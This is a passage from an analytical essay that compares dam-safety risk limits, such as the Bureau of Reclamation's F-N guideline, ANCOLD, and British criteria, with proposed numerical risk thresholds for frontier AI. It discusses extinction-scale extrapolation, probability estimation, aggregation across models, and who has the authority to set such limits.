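Koessler and colleagues reviewed aviation, nuclear power, aerospace, shipping, and the transport and storage of hazardous materials, but they do not name dams. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took their entire range from a 2016 survey that Stephanie Flamberg and others wrote to help American pipeline companies. Koessler and colleagues also cite that survey.

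Rose, Flamberg and colleagues (2016) presented the findings of *General Knowledge* to a working group of the US pipeline regulator. Their list of American agencies includes the Department of the Interior, which contains the Bureau of Reclamation, but they call their review of these agencies "cursory" and give no criterion for dams. For the Department of Defense, which includes the Corps of Engineers, they give criteria for handling explosives and developing weapons.

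The lenient end of the range comes from British advisers' study of Canvey Island, a cluster of hazardous plants on the Thames estuary. The risk that remained there after safety improvements was judged just tolerable following long public scrutiny, and in 1991 it became a limit of one accident with 500 or more deaths in 5,000 years. Extending that limit to 1,000 deaths along a line with a slope of minus one gives 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit covered a whole complex of plants, and Britain later set one ten times stricter for a single facility. An AI company that used the 1991 value for one model would be applying a limit for a group of hazards to a single hazard.

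Koessler and colleagues took their range for societal risk from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. The report plots ten limits for industrial plants, ships and dangerous cargo, but none for dams. For natural gas carried by rail, Ehrhart and colleagues recommended keeping the yearly probability of N or more deaths below 0.001/N. They adapted this limit from a fire-safety standard for gas plants, but it has the same slope and height as the sloping part of the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline.

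They also advised against the Dutch practice of dividing a route's risk by its length, under which a long route could pass while a short one with the same expected number of deaths failed. Similarly, a limit for each AI model could allow a company that releases many models to impose more total risk than a company that releases one.

### Where the dam limits fall

The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for 1,000 deaths is a chance of one in a million a year. This is 100 times stricter than the most lenient maximum that Anderson-Samways and colleagues reported and 10,000 times looser than the strictest.

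Koessler and colleagues report a range of one in a million to 1 in 100 billion, and both ends are levels that regulators deem acceptable. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treats 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's corresponding values, for fixed installations and tunnels, are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The Bureau's guideline belongs with the unacceptable levels, in the middle of their range, because ALARP still applies below it. Comparing it with the acceptable levels would make it seem the most lenient of all.

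| Limit | Highest yearly probability for 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1991, group of plants | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, later limit for a single facility | 1 in 100,000 |
| ANCOLD, existing dams | 1 in 100,000 |
| ANCOLD, new dams | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ehrhart and colleagues' proposal for gas by rail | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion |
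| Czech Republic, hazardous facilities | 1 in 10 billion |

The comparison is rough, because most of these limits apply to F-N curves, while the Bureau's applies to an f-N chart. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that the Czech limit may also be too strict for many of the facilities it covers.

Upper and lower levels can also be confused for individual risk. Koessler and colleagues write that many regulators use one in a million a year, which is 100 times stricter than the usual dam limit. But in Britain, one in a million is the broadly acceptable level for members of the public, and the maximum is one in 10,000, the same as for dams.

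Limits differ for accidents that kill more than 1,000 people. Hong Kong rules out such accidents at any probability, but Ehrhart and colleagues point out that it is difficult to prove that any real activity meets this standard. ANCOLD and the Bureau instead hold their limits constant in this range. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted the limit to keep falling in proportion as the toll rises to 10,000, 100,000 and a million. If the Bureau's limit kept falling this way above 1,000 deaths, it would reach 1 in a billion at a million deaths, which is 1,000 times stricter than the Bureau's actual guideline.

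### Dams as a warning and as a benchmark

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan use dams to argue that AI regulators should act before a disaster. They note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including Teton. Their source appears to be a 2011 chapter by Igor Linkov and colleagues on tolerable risk across government agencies, which Koessler and colleagues also cite.

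The example supports their point about timing, but the 1978 law did not set a risk threshold. The Bureau of Reclamation's first numerical guidelines came 21 years after Teton Dam failed, which suggests that a disaster can lead to a safety programme quickly, while usable numbers take much longer.

Behrens and Özcan chose nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation for their main comparison. They found that in these industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet it, and inspectors check. AI companies mostly govern themselves through voluntary commitments. Federal dams fit this pattern less well, because the Bureau both owns its dams and writes the guideline for them.

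Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* (2025) makes the most direct use of a dam guideline. The post lists safety standards from many fields and expresses them as base-10 log odds, so one in a million becomes about −6. The entry for dams gives the Bureau of Reclamation's sloping line and quotes the Bureau's statement that ALARP applies anywhere on the chart. Zamalloa-Chion concludes that most standards aim for failures to "basically never happen", and that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

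The dam guideline is an awkward example of a standard that strict. If each of the Bureau's 360 high-consequence dams and dikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the agency should expect about one failure every 28 years. The guideline also isn't a true upper bound, since dams may operate above it for years.

The list also mixes units. The limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour, which comes to 3 in a million a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. That is less strict than the dam limit of 1 in a million a year, although the unconverted figure looks 1,000 times stricter. These problems don't undermine Zamalloa-Chion's broader argument, which relies only on the observation that other fields demand very low probabilities for much smaller harms. Zamalloa-Chion does not propose a particular number for AI and opposes rules that would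 invite companies to produce "fake low probabilities".

### What developers and regulators do now

Official commitments allow numerical risk limits but do not require them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting where a model would be used. Koessler and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then published capability thresholds, but that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also asks companies to define risk levels by model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates.

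Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Anderson-Samways and colleagues examined. The 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for Risk Reports, which the company publishes with sensitive details removed and aims to submit to independent reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the authority to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had asked for more outside scrutiny of this kind, along with numerical thresholds. Without a numerical limit, reviewers can still check a company's evidence and reasoning, but they have no agreed figure for how much risk is too much.

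## Do the dam limits carry over to frontier AI?

Adopting a dam limit would give AI companies and their reviewers the agreed figure they lack. But the dam limits were written for structures that each threaten one valley and have a long record of failures. Frontier AI has no such record, and its worst accidents could affect everyone.

### Extending the line to extinction

The worst case in discussions of AI risk is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The Bureau of Reclamation's limit for an event of that size would depend heavily on which part of the guideline's line one extends. Extending the sloping part, which keeps expected deaths at 0.001 a year, would allow a probability of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Extending the flat part would allow a probability of one in a million a year, which averages 8,000 deaths a year, or 8 million times what the slope allows.

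The Bureau did not intend either figure for extinction. Its slope ends at 1,000 deaths, nearly seven orders of magnitude short of 8 billion. Extending it that far gives a probability of 1 in 8 trillion a year, or one event in a period almost 600 times the age of the universe, which no engineer could demonstrate. The flat part is meant to direct money to the Bureau's riskier dams. This use assumes that a dam failure is a local disaster from which the rest of the country recovers.

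Dam engineers disagree about the flat part. Because France and colleagues considered the choice of limit a policy matter, they only suggested in 2020 that the American agencies review the flat parts of their limits and adjust them if necessary. They also quoted a draft in which an ANCOLD working group argued for dropping the flat part of its own limit. The group believed modern dams could meet the sloping limit without it. It had also found that people treated dams close to the flat part as roughly tolerable, when applying ALARP strictly might have shown otherwise. The owner of an existing dam that could not meet the extended sloping line might have to plead exceptional circumstances and consult the government. New South Wales had already removed the flat part from its legal limits. The Bureau kept its own in 2022 and relied on a wider ALARP duty to deal with very large death tolls.

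A regulator can also end the limit line at a maximum number of deaths and ban anything that could kill more. The planning department in New South Wales would not consider any proposal that could kill more than 1,000 people, however small the chance. The state's dam regulator could not do the same, because some existing dams have more than 50,000 people at risk below them. A ban is easier to apply to something nobody has built yet, such as an AI system far more capable than people.

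A former ExxonMobil engineer argues for such a ban in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. A well-run refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one source. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere proved higher than 3 in a million. The engineer concedes that the survey figure covers the whole field, not one project for one year, and that the comparison ignores AI's benefits.

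Even so, 5 per cent spread evenly over 50 years is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the flat part of the Bureau's line. Anyone who accepts an estimate like that need not decide which part of the line to extend, because the risk is far above both. The choice matters to someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million a year, which is a tenth of the flat limit but 800,000 times the sloping one.

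Counting extinction as 8 billion deaths also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity in a risk assessment infinite. They offer ALARP as a way around this, since a developer could deploy a system once further safety measures would cost grossly more than they gained. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it. ALARP helps only once someone has put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability on other grounds.

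### Estimating the probability

Dams have an advantage over AI here, though a smaller one than their long record suggests. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 modern dams fail each year. France and colleagues show how analysts can use such a rate to check their estimates. If about 1 in 10,000 well-engineered dams fail each year, and internal erosion causes about 40 per cent of failures, the default estimate for internal erosion is 4 in 100,000 a year. Experts' estimates for many dams should average roughly that, or someone should explain why they don't. The reviewers warn that analysts can easily be overconfident that a particular dam is different.

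For any single dam, the probabilities still mainly reflect what experts believe. In the decade or so before the review, the agencies' geotechnical engineers had come to rely more on judgement, apparently because the profession has no agreed physical model of internal erosion. The Bureau's estimates of death tolls are rough too, typically uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction.

The reviewers accepted that the agencies needed expert judgement, but wanted them to use it with more discipline. They favoured panels of three to five experts with training in probability. They also thought that combining the experts' answers mathematically was generally better than the agencies' practice of having experts talk until they agree. Above all, they wanted the agencies to calibrate their estimates against past incidents, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done since 1979. Its analysts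 enter a near miss into a model of the plant and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was once the near miss had happened. Repeatedly high probabilities would suggest that the original risk estimates were too low.

The 2017 incident at Oroville Dam, which helped to prompt the review, exposed a weakness in how engineers choose which failures to estimate. An earlier study had identified that the main spillway's concrete chute could fail. The team did not analyse this further because they judged that a broken chute probably would not release the reservoir. France and colleagues think that judgement may well have been correct. But when the chute broke, the operators could no longer properly control the lake's level as water poured in. Water flowed over the emergency spillway and eroded the ground just below it, which led to the mass evacuation.

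The team had therefore thought of the event that started the crisis, but its screening rule removed that event because it kept only chains of events that ended in an uncontrolled release of water. France and colleagues recommended a broader scope and clearer criteria for dropping a failure mode. They also noted that the agencies' guidance on risk analysis did not discuss human error. An event tree includes only the chains that somebody thought to write down, but many operational accidents come from unusual combinations of ordinary events.

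AI developers face the same problem with much less experience. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this standard method doesn't transfer to AI because a neural network does not divide into parts in this way, its behaviour can change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. They begin with a systematic inventory of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, so that assessors do not consider only the best-known dangers. This would help with the problem at Oroville, although somebody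 must still decide which hazards deserve a full analysis.

Other researchers start from particular scenarios. In Murray and colleagues' (2025) method, analysts estimate how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, first without AI and then with it. Experts use an AI system's benchmark scores to judge how much to adjust each estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a network model designed for setting thresholds. The network model can show how one step depends on another and how defences reduce the risk, but in its standard form it cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

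Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who did not settle how to validate such models. Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but these AI catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Most of the models also treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. France and colleagues criticised the dam agencies for a similar assumption. Some researchers now use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates closely resemble the ones being assessed.

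They also warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because those methods cover a fraction of the ways a catastrophe could happen. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but not for showing that a system is within a limit, since the omitted scenarios could push the true risk above it.

A rough estimate can be enough for a decision if the whole plausible range of risk is on one side of the limit, as it is for some dams. If assessors put an AI risk somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, they know that it exceeds a limit of 1 in a million a year. Showing that a risk is below that limit is much harder, because they would have to rule out every higher estimate, including those from scenarios that nobody has modelled. With present methods, a dam-style limit could justify stopping an AI project more easily than approving one.

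### What the limit applies to

The Bureau of Reclamation judges each facility separately. A facility may include a main dam and the dikes that hold back the same lake, but the Bureau does not add together the risks from dams on two forks of a river, even if a city lies where the forks meet. If each fork has a dam with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing and flooding the city, the city's yearly risk is almost 2 in 10,000, yet each dam is within the basic limit.

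The guideline doesn't cap the total number of failures either. If every Bureau facility had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the Bureau could expect one failure every 28 years. But the United States has more than 91,000 dams, and about 17 per cent of them would probably kill somebody if they failed. If each of those had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the country could expect about three failures every two years. The Bureau's preference for changes that add no appreciable risk partly guards against this kind of growth, because it also covers new dams and the Bureau's portfolio as a whole.

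Judging each dam separately is easier to defend when different dams threaten different people. A global AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so everyone would face the combined risk from all models, like the city below the two forks. If ten companies each ran five models, and each model had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 20,000 per year.

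A limit for each company would stop a firm from multiplying its allowance by releasing more models, but the total allowed risk would still rise whenever a new company entered the market. A limit for the whole industry would fix the total, but someone would have to divide it among the companies. If the limit were 1 in a million, ten companies might get 1 in 10 million each, and an eleventh could join only if the others gave up part of their allowance. The three dam bodies do not divide a national limit among dam owners, so their practice does not show how to divide an industry limit fairly.

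Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, would use a narrower unit of assessment. They argue that engineers can assess safety only for a specific use in a specific setting, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A language model that helped to select military targets would have to meet a limit for that use, whatever its record in other uses. This approach is close to dam practice, where each risk estimate covers one structure at one site. It suits accidents in a known application better than misuse, because people who misuse a general-purpose model choose the application themselves.

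The limit on individual risk is also less protective when the whole world is exposed. Dam bodies usually allow the most exposed person up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and only a limited number of people live where any one dam could flood. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to the same risk, it would kill an average of 800,000 a year. People can at least move away from a dam if they know about the danger. France et al. (2020) found that the American agencies did not publish their flood maps, though the Corps intended to.

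Deliberate misuse also complicates the calculation because weak safeguards can attract attackers, whereas a weak spillway doesn't make a storm more likely. The risk from one company's model therefore depends partly on how well other companies protect theirs. AI can also increase several parts of the risk at once. Jackson and colleagues describe cyberattack models that include the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage done. If AI doubled all four, the expected damage would rise sixteenfold.

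When companies measure marginal risk, their choice of unit can determine the result. They also need a baseline, as the Corps of Engineers does when it counts incremental deaths. The Corps can calculate its baseline by modelling the same flood with the dam intact. Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline for AI to become harder to establish as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work. Eventually, an experiment with volunteers may be the only way to measure AI's contribution.

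Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and any one of ten equally capable models would raise it to 2 in 1,000. If attackers need only one model, the tenth adds almost nothing to the risk from the other nine. Every company could truthfully say this about its own model, even though the ten models together have doubled the risk. To detect the increase, a regulator would have to compare the risk with all ten models to the risk with none.

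### Who may set the limit

The Bureau of Reclamation set its risk limits for its own dams and mission, and it disclaims any broader view of how much risk society should accept. The American limits are only agency policy. Federal dam owners regulate themselves. France and colleagues saw no sign that the federal budget or audit offices had reviewed the limits, and they found that the agencies mostly informed interested parties about risk instead of consulting them. They think a democracy should decide through a political process how much risk is tolerable, and should coordinate the levels across industries. An AI company that adopted the Bureau's limits would therefore be adopting a level of risk that the public had not agreed to.

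Koessler and colleagues would leave AI risk limits to regulators. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the lack of agreed limits has already let developers set lax ones. They draw on the nuclear engineer and risk analysis pioneer Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy technical experts measure the risk and society's decision-makers decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of doing both jobs and of using an arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify loose standards. They object that developers' safety frameworks promise to avoid outcomes such as "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating a probability.

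The history of dam safety supports only part of this argument. Khlaaf and Myers West write that broad democratic deliberation largely produced America's safety limits, but the dam agencies wrote theirs without it. Those agencies are still more accountable than a private company, because Congress can order an outside review of their methods, as it did after Oroville.

Feakins and colleagues write that in other safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but usually has to work within established regulations and industry standards. They find that frontier AI lacks comparable standards. New laws have begun to supply parts of a threshold. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not set a maximum probability.

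People also disagree about whether AI regulators should borrow from older industries at all. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an unofficial post on the OECD's AI website, reports a discussion among AI developers, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. It lists participants' doubts about setting similar numerical limits for AI: the systems are new and constantly changing, there are few past incidents, and one system has many uses. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair answer to the point about novelty, but the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 could break a reactor accident into component failures and trace how they combined. Wisakanto and colleagues say assessors cannot readily do this with a neural network.

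If many industries had reached similar limits independently, their agreement would be some evidence that the numbers reflect what societies will accept. France and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison by Ball and Floyd, who found "a surprising degree of consistency" among F-N limits from different places and periods. But some of the consistency comes from copying, as with ANCOLD's nuclear curves and the Bureau of Reclamation's 1 in 10,000. The dam regulator in New South Wales marked off deaths above 1,000 on its chart mainly as a compromise with the planning department's ban, and the Corps of Engineers considered that chart when it wrote its own guidelines.

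Other limits agree because they were also based on the risks that people normally accept in daily life. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, and Britain's nuclear regulators reached the same figure from a similar starting point. Their agreement supports the figure somewhat more than copying would, but only as a limit on one person's risk. It does not show what probability of a disaster that kills millions would be acceptable.

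Experience with a borrowed limit can still show that it works. The Bureau of Reclamation has used the basic values of its limits since 1997, and France and colleagues found that risk analysis had substantially improved how the Bureau and the Corps decide which dams to repair first. This is good evidence that an agency can run a safety programme around such numbers, but much weaker evidence that the same numbers are right for AI, a use that none of the bodies that passed them on had considered.
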